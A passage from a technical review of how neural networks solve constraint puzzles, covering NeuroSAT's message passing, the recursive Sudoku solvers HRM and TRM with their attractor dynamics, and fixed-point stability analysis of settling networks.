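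Training on a record of the search helps most with puzzles that require guessing. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the same architecture on traces that included guesses and dead ends, and it solved 98.9% of unfiltered puzzles, compared with 67.2% for Shah and colleagues' model. The two models differed in their training puzzles and in how they encoded moves, so the traces may not account for the whole gap. Sudoku is also an easy case for this approach. Giannoulis and colleagues found that about 99.8% of random puzzles need at most one well-chosen guess, after which naked and hidden singles complete the grid.

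There is good evidence that traces make each pass easier, but none of these papers shows that they also make the network easier for researchers to interpret. That is an inference, and traces can't fully explain why researchers could explain these networks, since the other two don't write any. The 2-SAT transformer has few enough possibilities to check them all at once. The Sokoban network searches in its internal state, as recursive Sudoku solvers that write no steps must also do.

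In Sokoban, local structure seems to make the network easier to understand, partly filling the role that traces play in Sudoku. The kernels cover only a 3×3 area, so each application moves plan information by one square, and the same few weights apply everywhere on the board. Local connections aren't enough on their own, because a large grid of units can behave in complicated ways even if each unit responds only to its neighbours. It also helps that most of the channels have a plain meaning, such as "push this box right", and that the weights between them correspond to recognisable operations. In the terms of the unrolling objection, the useful description here is the short rule that produces the run, and the researchers found it by studying the parts.

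These results suggest that circuit analysis works when each update depends on a small amount of information that researchers can name. Researchers can test this on the part of the Sudoku model that remains unexplained. To notice a contradiction, the model only needs to detect an empty cell with no possible digits left, which is hardly more complicated than detecting a naked single, a cell with one possible digit left. If this is right, researchers should be able to find neurons or directions that represent cells with no options, and removing them should stop the model from abandoning bad branches. It should be harder to explain how the model tracks which placements survive a failed branch, because that depends on the order of everything the model has written.

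A cleaner test would compare the circuits of two transformers that differ only in whether they learned from traces, using puzzles easy enough for both to solve. In Shah and colleagues' results, one model solved 87% of puzzles and another solved 7%. With a gap that large, a circuit missing from the weaker model may only mean that it never learned to solve the puzzles.

There is also a selection effect, because researchers chose all three networks partly for being small and performing one well-defined task. The best-explained parts are also the most regular ones, while how the Sudoku network chooses a guess and how the Sokoban network switches between boxes are still unexplained. These cases show that a network can satisfy many constraints, and even revise its answer repeatedly, and still have parts with clear functions, but they are much weaker evidence that most constraint-solving networks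 have such parts.

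## How do message-passing networks solve satisfiability problems?

A message-passing network, also called a graph neural network or GNN, keeps a vector for every variable and every constraint in a problem, and repeatedly updates each vector using those of its neighbours. NeuroSAT, a 2018 network of this kind, decides whether a logical formula has a solution. A formula with 40 variables needs about 50,000 messages. Researchers have looked for a known algorithm that behaves like the network, and have not tried to trace the messages.

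### One round of messages

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, extends the 2-SAT problem to clauses of any length. Consider a formula with two clauses:

a or b

not a or b

Making b true satisfies both clauses, whatever the value of a. If b is false, a would have to be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the second. A literal is a variable or its negation, so the formula has four literals (a, not a, b and not b).

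Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, represent a formula as a graph. Each literal and each clause is a node with a vector of 128 numbers, and a link joins each clause to the literals it contains. One round of NeuroSAT has two steps:

1. Each clause adds up the messages from its literals and updates its vector. The first clause receives messages from a and b, and the second from not a and b.
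2. Each literal adds up the messages from its clauses and updates its vector, also taking into account the vector of its negation. Here b receives two messages, a and not a receive one each, and not b receives none.

The same learned functions compute every message and update, so one trained network can run on formulas of any size for any number of rounds.

All the literals start with the same vector. After one round, b and not b differ because they received different numbers of messages. But a and not a always have identical vectors, because swapping them only swaps the two clauses. This does no harm here, since a can take either value. If the clauses were "a or b" and "not a or not b", however, the two variables would have to differ, and NeuroSAT could never settle on either of the two solutions. Hopfield and Tank had to add noise to their starting state for a similar reason.

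### What NeuroSAT learned from a single bit

Selsam and colleagues trained the network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, telling it only whether each one was satisfiable. The formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed by a single negation. In a 40-variable formula, that is one change among about a thousand occurrences of literals, so crude statistics wouldn't reveal the answer. After 26 rounds of message passing, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

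The network's output is the average of votes from every literal. On a satisfiable formula, nearly all the literals vote "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for many rounds. A few scattered literals then change their votes, and suddenly almost all of them vote "satisfiable" with high confidence. After this transition, the votes stop changing. If the transition never happens, the literals keep voting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for as long as the network runs.

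At the transition, the literals' vectors also separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues treated one cluster as true and the other as false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied the formula in 70% of satisfiable cases, nearly as many as the network classified correctly. NeuroSAT had therefore learned to find solutions, although its training data contained none.

The network also solves more formulas when given extra rounds. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, but 25% in about four times as many. This improvement is expected from a network that settles and is hard to explain with a fixed sequence of 26 steps.

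However, the architecture doesn't determine which algorithm the network learns. When Selsam and colleagues trained it on formulas whose unsatisfiable versions each contained one of three small contradictions, the network learned to recognise those contradictions instead of searching for solutions. Explaining how such a network works therefore requires studying the trained network as well as its design.

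NeuroSAT was never a competitive solver. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues found that a version of it solved 84% of satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 48% of those with four, while a conventional local search solved 99.98% and 95%. More recent work uses graph networks to guide conventional solvers, as in Tönshoff and Grohe's *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2026).

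### Truth values as unit vectors

Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, propose that NeuroSAT turns the yes-or-no question into the optimisation problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. On this view, each round is a step towards lowering an implicit energy, which unsatisfied clauses raise. Nobody has derived this energy from the weights, so Hůla and colleagues compare the network with semidefinite relaxation, whose objective is explicit.

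To build the relaxation, let every variable be 1 or −1, and add an extra variable t that stands for "true". A variable counts as true if it equals t. The score for the clause "a or b" is

¼(1 + ta) + ¼(1 + tb) + ¼(1 − ab)

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. For "not a or b", the sign of a is reversed. The two scores add up to

3/2 + ½tb

so the total is 2 if b is true and 1 if b is false, and a drops out.

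The relaxation then replaces each number with a unit vector and each product with an inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Values can now change gradually. In the example, maximising the score turns b's vector towards t and leaves a's vector where it is. At the end, a variable counts as true if its vector is less than 90° from t.

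Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, show that maximising such a score can be a form of message passing. Their simplest example is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node's vector changes by

vᵢ ← normalise(vᵢ − η Σ vⱼ)

where the sum runs over the node's neighbours, η is the step size, and normalising restores the vector's length to 1. Linked nodes push each other's vectors apart. If two linked vectors start at right angles and η is ½, they are 143° apart after one round and 167° apart after two. Yau and colleagues prove that networks with suitable weights can do the equivalent for a large class of constraint problems, but the proof doesn't show that training gave NeuroSAT such weights.

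To test this, Hůla and colleagues took several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause and computed the relaxation's score from the network's vectors after each round. The score rose, then levelled off below the score a semidefinite solver reached. Part of this gap may arise because NeuroSAT doesn't represent t explicitly, so the researchers had to estimate it by averaging the vectors of literals that ended up true.

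The rising score is weak evidence for the relaxation. When every vector points along t or directly away from it, the score equals the number of satisfied clauses, so almost any method that gradually satisfies more clauses would raise the score.

Hůla and colleagues also intervened on a simplified NeuroSAT that starts from random vectors. With one start per formula, the network solved 80% of 5,000 satisfiable 40-variable formulas, and with 32 starts it solved 89%. They then used 16 starts, fixed the variables whose vectors were closest to the average "true" or "false" vector, simplified the formula and ran the network again. This solved 94%, with no more runs in total than the 32-start method.

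These results show that the starting state affects where the network ends up, and that distance from the average vectors is a useful measure of confidence. They don't favour the relaxation over other algorithms as an explanation of the network's behaviour, because restarts help many kinds of search, and the idea of fixing the most confident variables came from a different method, belief propagation. The paper says the precise mechanism needs more research.

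### How unsatisfied clauses fall

In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues counted the unsatisfied clauses after each round. In their 40-variable formulas, which have about 228 clauses, a random assignment leaves about 21 unsatisfied. The network satisfied most of these in the first few rounds and then improved slowly. On some formulas, especially unsatisfiable ones, the count occasionally rose again, so the count itself can't be an energy function. A smoother quantity computed from the vectors might still fall throughout, but it would need to be tested separately.

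Mojžíšek and colleagues had trained this network on satisfying assignments, so it is less surprising that it reduces the number of unsatisfied clauses. But Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, found the same pattern in a NeuroSAT trained only on yes-or-no labels. The network changed many variables in early rounds and few in later ones. They compared this behavior to GSAT, a greedy local search that flips one variable at a time to leave as few clauses unsatisfied as possible. They found no sign that the network had learned backtracking search.

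The falling curve is therefore consistent with both a semidefinite relaxation and a greedy local search, but neither matches the network perfectly. NeuroSAT changes many variables at once, which a relaxation can do but GSAT can't. However, a semidefinite relaxation has essentially no bad local optima if its vectors have enough dimensions, and Mojžíšek and colleagues saw their network get stuck. They conclude that its implicit objective has a different, non-convex shape, and they leave deriving the network's updates from an objective to future work.

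### The concept of support

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked inside NeuroSAT for quantities that human designers use in SAT algorithms. The most important was support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one there. If a and b are both true in the two-clause formula, b supports "not a or b", while neither variable supports "a or b". Flipping a variable breaks exactly the clauses it supports, so flipping a variable that supports no clauses breaks none.

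They ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on random formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. Two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation, averaged over rounds and formulas. A literal's sign along the first direction gave its current truth value, and its distance from zero increased with support. Variables without support mostly lay within 2 units of zero, and NeuroSAT went on to change these variables.

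The method finds the directions without using support as a label, so it is less likely than a trained probe to pick out information that makes up only a tiny part of the state. But it doesn't show that the network uses support. On formulas near the limit of satisfiability, variables supporting one clause were in the expected range 76% of the time in successful runs, 60% in runs that ended close to a solution, and 43% in runs that ended far from one. Shoham and colleagues take this as evidence that the network needs support, but poor encoding could equally result from failure.

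In another test, the researchers changed formulas with 1,000 variables and about 15,000 clauses. They chose three variables that have the same values in every solution and added one clause that contradicted all three. NeuroSAT moved those variables into the range for zero support. Adding a clause on three less constrained variables had no such effect. The researchers judged both results by looking at plots.

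They summarise NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm:

1. Give each variable the value that makes its more frequent literal true.
2. For about 30 rounds, compute support while changing tens of variables per round.
3. After that, change fewer than two variables per round on average, favouring those with little support.

The first step exactly matches NeuroSAT's assignment after one round. In the two-clause formula, for example, b appears twice and not b never appears, so b becomes true. The second step leaves a large gap in the explanation, because Shoham and colleagues don't say what determines the network's early changes, even though those changes bring it closer to a solution.

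They turned the third step into a program, SupportSAT-01. Two thirds of the time it flips a variable with no support in some unsatisfied clause, and otherwise it flips a variable that supports one clause. It converged about 1.5 times as fast as WalkSAT, a classic local search that flips variables from unsatisfied clauses, but more slowly than NeuroSAT. Support is therefore useful for solving these formulas, but the program doesn't capture everything that makes NeuroSAT effective.

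The researchers also trained a simpler network, with 91% fewer parameters, to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors. The main text describes its accuracy as identical, but the appendix shows that it solved far fewer hard formulas:

| Clauses per variable | NeuroSAT solved | Simplified network solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 67% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 16% |

Even a perfect copy would have said little about support, because the simpler network learned to imitate a compressed version of the whole state.

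### How strong are the matches?

| Claim about NeuroSAT | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The clusters encode a solution | Decoded assignments satisfy the formulas | Direct check |
| The starting state affects the answer | New starts solve more formulas | Intervention |
| Distance from the average vectors measures confidence | Fixing the closest variables helps solve more formulas | Intervention |
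| The updates resemble a semidefinite relaxation | The relaxation's score rises | Resemblance |
| The network represents support | The main direction of variation tracks it | Resemblance, plus a response to changed inputs |
| Low-support flips explain the later rounds | SupportSAT-01 beats WalkSAT but not NeuroSAT | Partial working replacement |

These studies have stronger evidence for what the network's states mean than for how it updates them. Their claims about the updates rest mostly on similarities between the network's behavior and a proposed algorithm. Palumbo and colleagues replaced the stages of a 2-SAT transformer one at a time with those of their proposed algorithm, but none of these studies does this with the network's updates.

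The relaxation and support accounts may also be partly compatible. In the two-clause formula, the relaxation pulls b towards "true" and does not pull a either way. Whichever value a takes, b supports one clause and a supports none. If the relaxation generally pulls harder on variables that more clauses depend on, a network that follows it would appear to encode support without using support to decide which variables to flip.

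Intervening on the vectors could help separate these possibilities. A researcher could move a high-support variable's vector into the zero-support range without changing the variable's truth value, then let the network continue. If NeuroSAT uses the vector's position to choose which variables to flip, this variable should flip unusually often. If the position only reflects the influence of the variable's clauses, those clauses should push the vector back within a few rounds.

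## What do recursive puzzle solvers do between question and answer?

NeuroSAT is built with a node for every literal and clause, so its messages follow the constraints of the formula. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), instead receive a Sudoku as a string of 81 symbols and have to learn the rules from about a thousand solved puzzles. The transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied recorded every digit and guess as text, but HRM and TRM revise a hidden state many times and then output the whole grid at once. Researchers disagree about whether this process amounts to guessing.

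### A small block applied many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built HRM from two four-layer transformers. One updates a fast state z_L and the other a slow state z_H. If x stands for the puzzle, one cycle is

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Two cycles make a segment, and a full run has 16 segments, each starting from the state at the end of the previous one. A final layer converts z_H into the grid. HRM has 27 million parameters, but because it reuses them, a full run passes through the equivalent of 384 layers.

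The model must produce a complete solution after every segment, and training updates its weights each time. A small extra output, the halting head, learns to indicate whether the model can stop, so that training can move on to another puzzle. The test puzzles come from Sudoku-Extreme, where a good conventional solver backtracks 22 times on average. HRM solved 55.0% of them, while a single-pass transformer of the same size, trained on the same thousand puzzles, solved none.

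Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two transformers with a single two-layer network. TRM's state also has two parts, an answer y and a working memory z:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Three of these rounds make a segment. With only 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles.

Wang and colleagues compared HRM's two states to slow planning and fast detailed computation in the brain, but later results give little support for fixed roles. Rodrigues and Kang found that a looped transformer with one state did slightly better than HRM on Sudoku. When they copied states between runs on different mazes, copying z_L at the fourth step or later destroyed about half of the valid paths, while copying z_H had little effect until the last step. But in Sudoku, z_H carries the developing solution.

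The slow state may mainly prevent overfitting. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a plain one-state version that solved 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of the test puzzles. When they made parts of the state change slowly and read the answer only from the slowest half, the test score rose to 91.2%.

### The one-step gradient and its assumption

Training a looped network normally means tracing errors back through every update, which takes more memory the longer the run. Wang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the state reaches a fixed point, z* = F(z*, x), where F stands for the repeated update. If θ stands for the weights, a small change in them then moves the fixed point by

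dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

The same inverse adds up all the paths through a loop. The one-step gradient keeps only I, the first term of the inverse's series, so training traces errors back through just the last update of each transformer.

The approximation requires the state to have settled and the Jacobian J to be small. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that HRM's state has settled, because training applies the formula after only four updates. Even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted, the fixed-point residual stayed well above zero. Backpropagating through a full round of seven updates instead raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

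Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a solver that searches for a fixed point at every step. Training slowed and the results got worse, which suggested that "converging to a fixed-point is not essential". But that experiment concerned updates within a segment during training, and a state that is still changing after seven updates could settle over the hundreds of updates in a full run.

### Failing with one blank cell

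Ren and Liu tested the assumption on whole segments. If HRM has learned to stop at solutions, it should leave a correct grid unchanged. It did so on the hard puzzles it was trained for. They then took completed grids and blanked out one row or one cell. HRM often found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles with one blank cell, it was wrong throughout. The architecture doesn't force HRM to copy the given clues, so it can overwrite those too.

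Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to how rarely it trains on nearly finished ones. Every training puzzle is hard, and the one-step gradient trains each segment to finish the puzzle by itself. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of its blanks filled in, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This is good evidence that the lack of easy training puzzles contributed to the failures, but weaker evidence that the one-step gradient did, because they left it in place.

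The failures also make it unlikely that HRM works like a conventional solver, for which one blank cell is the easiest case. Wang and colleagues had decoded a grid at each step and thought the sequence resembled depth-first search, a form of backtracking, but they said they had no definitive answer. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) shows a TRM run that looks less orderly. Over 32 steps, one cell switches back and forth between 2 and 6, with a 3 appearing once, while other cells lose correct digits and regain them. A depth-first search would rule out one option before moving to the next.

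### A long plateau, then a sudden answer

HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many puzzles. But Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays flat for many segments, then falls to zero within one or a few. The average can still be smooth because different puzzles can reach zero at different segments. If a sixteenth of the puzzles jumped to the right answer in each of the 16 segments, for example, the average error would fall in a straight line.

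They plotted the hidden state's path along the two directions in which it varied most, and found four types of run:

- **Trivial success:** the state reaches the solution within a few segments and stays there.
- **Non-trivial success:** it lingers in one region for many segments, then leaps in a new direction and arrives at the solution almost immediately.
- **Trivial failure:** it wanders or oscillates without settling.
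- **Non-trivial failure:** it settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* describes TRM runs on other kinds of pencil puzzle that succeed quickly, succeed after a delay or fail. The failed runs keep oscillating within a limited region. When the researchers reran one failed puzzle 100 times with random noise added at every step, 8 of the runs escaped that region and reached the right answer.

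The non-trivial cases led Ren and Liu to the rival attractors described earlier, one correct and one wrong. To find out why the wrong one holds the state, they counted rule violations in the grid ŷ that each state decodes to:

E(ŷ) = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the nine digits, and count(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in u. A digit that appears three times in one row therefore adds 2.

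E had a shallow local minimum near the wrong attractor. Along a straight line from there to the correct attractor, E rose slightly and then fell to zero. A network that always reduced the number of violations could not get past that rise and would get stuck, as in the 4×4 grid made from halves of two solutions.

Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may implicitly minimise some quantity like E, but they say it would be "premature" to conclude that it runs an optimisation algorithm on E. Their caution is justified, and E describes at most part of what makes a wrong state attractive. The ridge comes from a two-dimensional slice through the state space for one example, which doesn't show that E falls during ordinary runs. E also ignores the clues, so a legal grid that overwrites one of them scores zero even though it is wrong.

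### From 55.0% to 96.9%

If a run fails because it ends up at the wrong attractor, a different run might succeed. Pushing the state directly usually destroys its coherence, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead. In relabelling, they swap the digits (every 1 becomes a 5, for example), have HRM solve the new puzzle, and swap the digits back. In bootstrapping, they run ten versions of HRM saved at different points in the second half of training. Both methods discard runs that never halt and choose the answer by vote among the rest.

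| Changes to HRM | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Simplified training puzzles | 59.9% |
| Bootstrapping | 64.2% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% |
| Simplified puzzles and relabelling | 78.4% |
| Simplified puzzles and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| Bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Separately, the three changes add 4.9, 9.2 and 18.2 points, a total of 32.3, but together they add 41.9. The simplified puzzles help more when there is a vote, adding 11.5 points on top of the other two methods, possibly because the right answer only has to be the most common one to win, so making each run a little more reliable can change many results.

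Relabelling gives the clearest evidence about the mechanism. The names of the digits don't affect a Sudoku's logic, and HRM had seen relabelled puzzles in training, yet nine relabelled copies raised accuracy by 18.2 points. Whether HRM solves a puzzle must therefore depend partly on details unrelated to the puzzle's difficulty. The saved versions also solved different puzzles, so an explanation based on one version may not fit another.

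On mazes, unlike Sudoku, HRM either found a path almost immediately or failed, and wrong attractors were rare. Most failures occurred because it did not stay at a solution. Bootstrapping raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while relabelling (here, swapping the start and the goal) added only 2.2 points. But these mazes often have several equally short paths, and the scoring accepts only one of them. Huang and colleagues think this ambiguity prevents models from learning reliable attractors, so the maze results are weaker evidence about the mechanism than the Sudoku results.

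### Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang and colleagues start from the same picture of attractors but reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that a recursive solver generalises because training creates attractors that correspond to correct solutions. Their model, Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR), solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary 64-layer network.

That comparison changes several things at once. Huang and colleagues made a more closely matched one between a network with 42 separate blocks and a network that applied two blocks 21 times. Both did the same amount of computation per puzzle and solved about 94% of their training puzzles, but the 42-block network solved only 2.6% of new puzzles, while the two-block network solved 32.6%. Repetition by itself therefore made a large difference, even with a twentieth of the parameters. Longer runs, with a weight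 update after every segment, raised the result to 74.7%, and adding TRM's two states and learned halting raised it to 84.8%.

EqR adds random starting states and a little noise at each update during training. With these changes, accuracy reached 86.4% on Sudoku and rose from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with only one shortest path. The rest of the improvement on Sudoku came from more computation at test time. Accuracy rose to 93.0% when each run continued for 64 segments instead of 16, and to 99.8% with 128 such runs from different starting states. On a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles, the same amount of computation gave 97.9%. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two figures probably come from slightly different set-ups.

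Across these experiments, a lower fixed-point residual went with a lower error. A short calculation shows why it might. Suppose that the update is a contraction near an attractor z*, with L as its shrinking factor. The distance from z to z* can't be more than the residual plus L times that same distance, so

distance from z to z* ≤ residual / (1 − L)

If L is 0.9 and the residual is 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the attractor z*. If the right digits also score higher than the alternatives by a clear margin at z*, a state that close decodes to the right grid.

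But this only works if z* is not a spurious attractor. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing the run with the smallest residual from many runs. This was at least as accurate as a majority vote for EqR, but could be less accurate for ordinary TRM. A small residual is therefore a sign of correctness only if the model has been trained so that small residuals go with correct answers.

They also ran each of 256 puzzles from 512 random starting states and sorted the results into four types of landscape, each of which predicts what extra computation will do.

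| Landscape | Longer runs | More starting states |
|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | No help | No help |
| Correct and wrong attractors | Help only in the right basin | Help most |
| One correct attractor, hard to reach | Help a run that is already close | Help, depending on the size of the basin |
| One correct attractor, easy to reach | Help reliably | Add little |

How much a longer run helps varies across other models and puzzles. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, running TRM 100 times as long raised accuracy on pencil puzzles only from 81.2% to 83.4%. Using the same computation for 100 noisy runs, and choosing among them with the halting head, gave 94.6%. On Sudoku-Extreme, running Glass and colleagues' one-state model for 64 segments instead of 16 raised accuracy from 91.2% to 96.7%, which solved more than 60% of the puzzles it had been failing on, without noise or restarts.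 *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) likewise found that TRM keeps solving more hard Sudokus when it runs far past its training limit.

### Guessing or learned attractors?

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Runs move towards attractors, some of which are wrong. The starting state affects which attractor a run reaches, so running the model several times helps. Neither account includes an ordered search through possibilities.

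Ren and Liu call this guessing for two main reasons. Most segments seem to make no progress, and extra attempts help a great deal, whereas someone who reasons carefully through a problem should gain little from trying again.

The second reason is weak, because restarts also help local search, which isn't guessing. HRM's attempts are also far better than random guesses. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids, and a single run finds the correct grid for more than half of the puzzles.

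The halting head is also hard to reconcile with simple guessing. Across those 100 noisy runs of TRM, choosing the run the head rated highest gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for taking the most common answer. At least one run was correct for 96.0% of the puzzles, so the head nearly always picked out a right answer when there was one. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) uses the head during the run to give more weight to trajectories it rates highly, which raised a TRM-style model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9% to 98.0% without retraining. If these models guess, they also check their answers, although checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one.

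The first reason depends on whether a flat error means that nothing is happening. A solver can make progress while its error stays flat. Take the one-variable solver from earlier, which replaces x by 1.25x − 0.25x³, and count its answer as right once x is above 0.5. If x starts at 0.01, the answer is wrong for 17 steps and right from the 18th. The success would look sudden to anyone who saw only whether the answer was right, but x grew at every step, and by nearly a quarter each time for most of the wait.

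Strictly speaking, the plateau can be time spent at a wrong attractor only in runs that never escape it. HRM has no randomness during a run, so its state can't leave an attractor's basin once inside. A run that stays near a wrong grid for a while and later succeeds may instead have been moving slowly past a saddle point, a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. Each segment would then bring the state closer to leaving, even while the decoded grid stayed wrong.

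So sudden success doesn't imply that the model is guessing. "Guessing" better describes the relabelling result, where the outcome depends on something irrelevant to the puzzle. The attractor account explains more of the evidence, including why some failed runs need more steps and others need a new start. But most of EqR's evidence comes from a model trained specifically to produce good attractors, so it can't show that HRM has them. The account also doesn't explain how the rules of Sudoku shape each update, even if it is right about where runs end.

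Rodrigues and Kang looked inside HRM and describe what they found as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". Probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a row, column or box rule. But removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones, so there is little evidence that HRM relies on them.

Rodrigues and Kang then tried sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features lowered cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. In an HRM trained with errors traced back through more of the updates, both removals lowered accuracy by about 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread widely across the state. That may be right, but replacing the state with an autoencoder's imperfect copy can itself lower accuracy, and this would affect both conditions equally. The most active features also may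 not be the most important.

Their evidence for gradual refinement has a similar weakness. Freezing z_H early in a run did more harm than freezing it late, and moving a later z_H into an earlier step slightly improved accuracy. Both results are averages over puzzles, so they could come from sudden jumps that happen at different times in different puzzles. Moving a later state into an earlier step is also much like giving the model extra steps, which would help whether it improves gradually or in jumps.

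A more direct test would use only the plateaus of runs that eventually succeed. Researchers could train a simple probe on the hidden state to predict how many segments remain before the answer becomes right, then test it on new puzzles. If the probe predicts well while the decoded grid is still wrong and its error is flat, the network is making progress that the output doesn't show. If no such probe works, that would favour Ren and Liu's view, though the network could still be making progress that a simple probe can't detect.

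## What does stability analysis reveal about a settling network?

A puzzle-solving network that keeps returning a wrong grid may be permanently stuck, or it may only need more steps. Researchers can often find out which by using stability analysis, a method from the study of dynamical systems. They treat the network's whole state as one moving point, find the places where the point stops, measure whether small disturbances grow or shrink there, and map which starting states lead where. They can do this without explaining what any single unit does.

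### Finding the places where a network stops

Running a network until it stops finds attractors but misses saddle points, because a state near a saddle point eventually drifts away. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for any state that the update barely changes. If f is the update, the quantity to minimise is

q(z) = ½ ‖f(z) − z‖²

which is half the square of the fixed-point residual. The weights stay as they are, and an optimiser adjusts the state z until q stops falling. Since q is zero only at fixed points, a search that reaches zero has found one. Researchers repeat the search from many starting points, usually states that the network visits while doing its task.

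The one-variable solver updates x to 1.25x − 0.25x³. Starting from x = 0.2, minimising q leads to the repelling fixed point at 0, while running the solver leads to 1.

Sometimes the search ends where q is small but not zero. Suppose each step adds g + x² to x. When g is −0.01, there is an attractor at −0.1 and a repelling fixed point at 0.1. As g rises, the two move toward each other, meet when g reaches 0, and vanish when g becomes positive. When g is 0.01, there is no fixed point, but x still takes 27 steps to get from −0.5 to 0.5. When g is 0.0001, it takes more than 300. Sussillo and Barak call the slow region that remains a ghost. According to *A ghost mechanism* (2025), a ghost in a large network can quickly draw nearby states into a narrow channel, which they then pass through slowly.

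Sussillo and Barak tried their search on a 1,000-unit network that had learned to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddle points with a single unstable direction, and these controlled the switches between memories. As the researchers strengthened a pulse meant to flip one bit, the state passed closer to a saddle point, until it crossed over to the new memory. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Researchers still use this search. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, accepts a state as a fixed point when its squared residual is below 10⁻¹⁰.

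### Why a large gain need not prevent settling

The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each fixed point and find its eigenvalues. Each update multiplies a small error along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so after k steps the error has changed by a factor of λᵏ. Complex eigenvalues also rotate the error. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, all small errors shrink toward zero and the fixed point is an attractor. Each eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1 adds a direction in which small errors grow.

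Eigenvalues also determine how fast the network settles. An error shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1/|ln |λ|| steps, which is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, 9.5 steps for 0.9 and about 100 steps for 0.99.

The largest singular value of the Jacobian measures something else, the most that a single update can stretch an error in any direction. It can be far above 1 at an attractor. Let a and b be small errors in two units, and let each step change them as follows:

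a ← 0.5a + 10b

b ← 0.5b

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the largest singular value is just over 10. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, the next values of a are 10, 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.1. By the eighth step the whole error is smaller than it was at the start. The growth is temporary because b affects a but not the reverse.

If an error temporarily grows large enough, it can carry the state into another basin before the error starts to shrink. An attractor with a large singular value may therefore be easy to leave in a few directions.

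While the state is still moving, the Jacobian changes from step to step, and the eigenvalues of one Jacobian no longer predict the long run. Researchers then start a second run a tiny distance from the first and compute a Lyapunov growth rate:

(1/k) ln(distance after k steps / distance at the start)

A negative rate means the runs come together. If the distance halves at every step, the rate is −0.69. A rate that stays positive while the network's state stays within bounds is a sign of chaos.

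### Running a Sudoku solver for 512 steps

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports these measurements for two versions of TRM, one with attention and one that uses an MLP to mix information between cells. A full run of either version normally has 16 segments, or steps. On 1,000 very hard Sudokus, continuing to 512 steps raised the attention version's accuracy from 59.2% to 87.5% and the MLP version's from 74.4% to 91.9%. For each version, more than two thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished runs.

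These figures count a puzzle as solved once the right grid has appeared, but the grid nearly always stays. Of the 875 puzzles that the attention version solved, 859 never lost their solution, and the other 16 lost it but had regained it by step 512. Difficulty, measured by how often a conventional solver backtracked, doesn't explain which puzzles took longer. The median was 27 backtracks for puzzles that the attention version solved within 16 steps and 20 for those it never solved.

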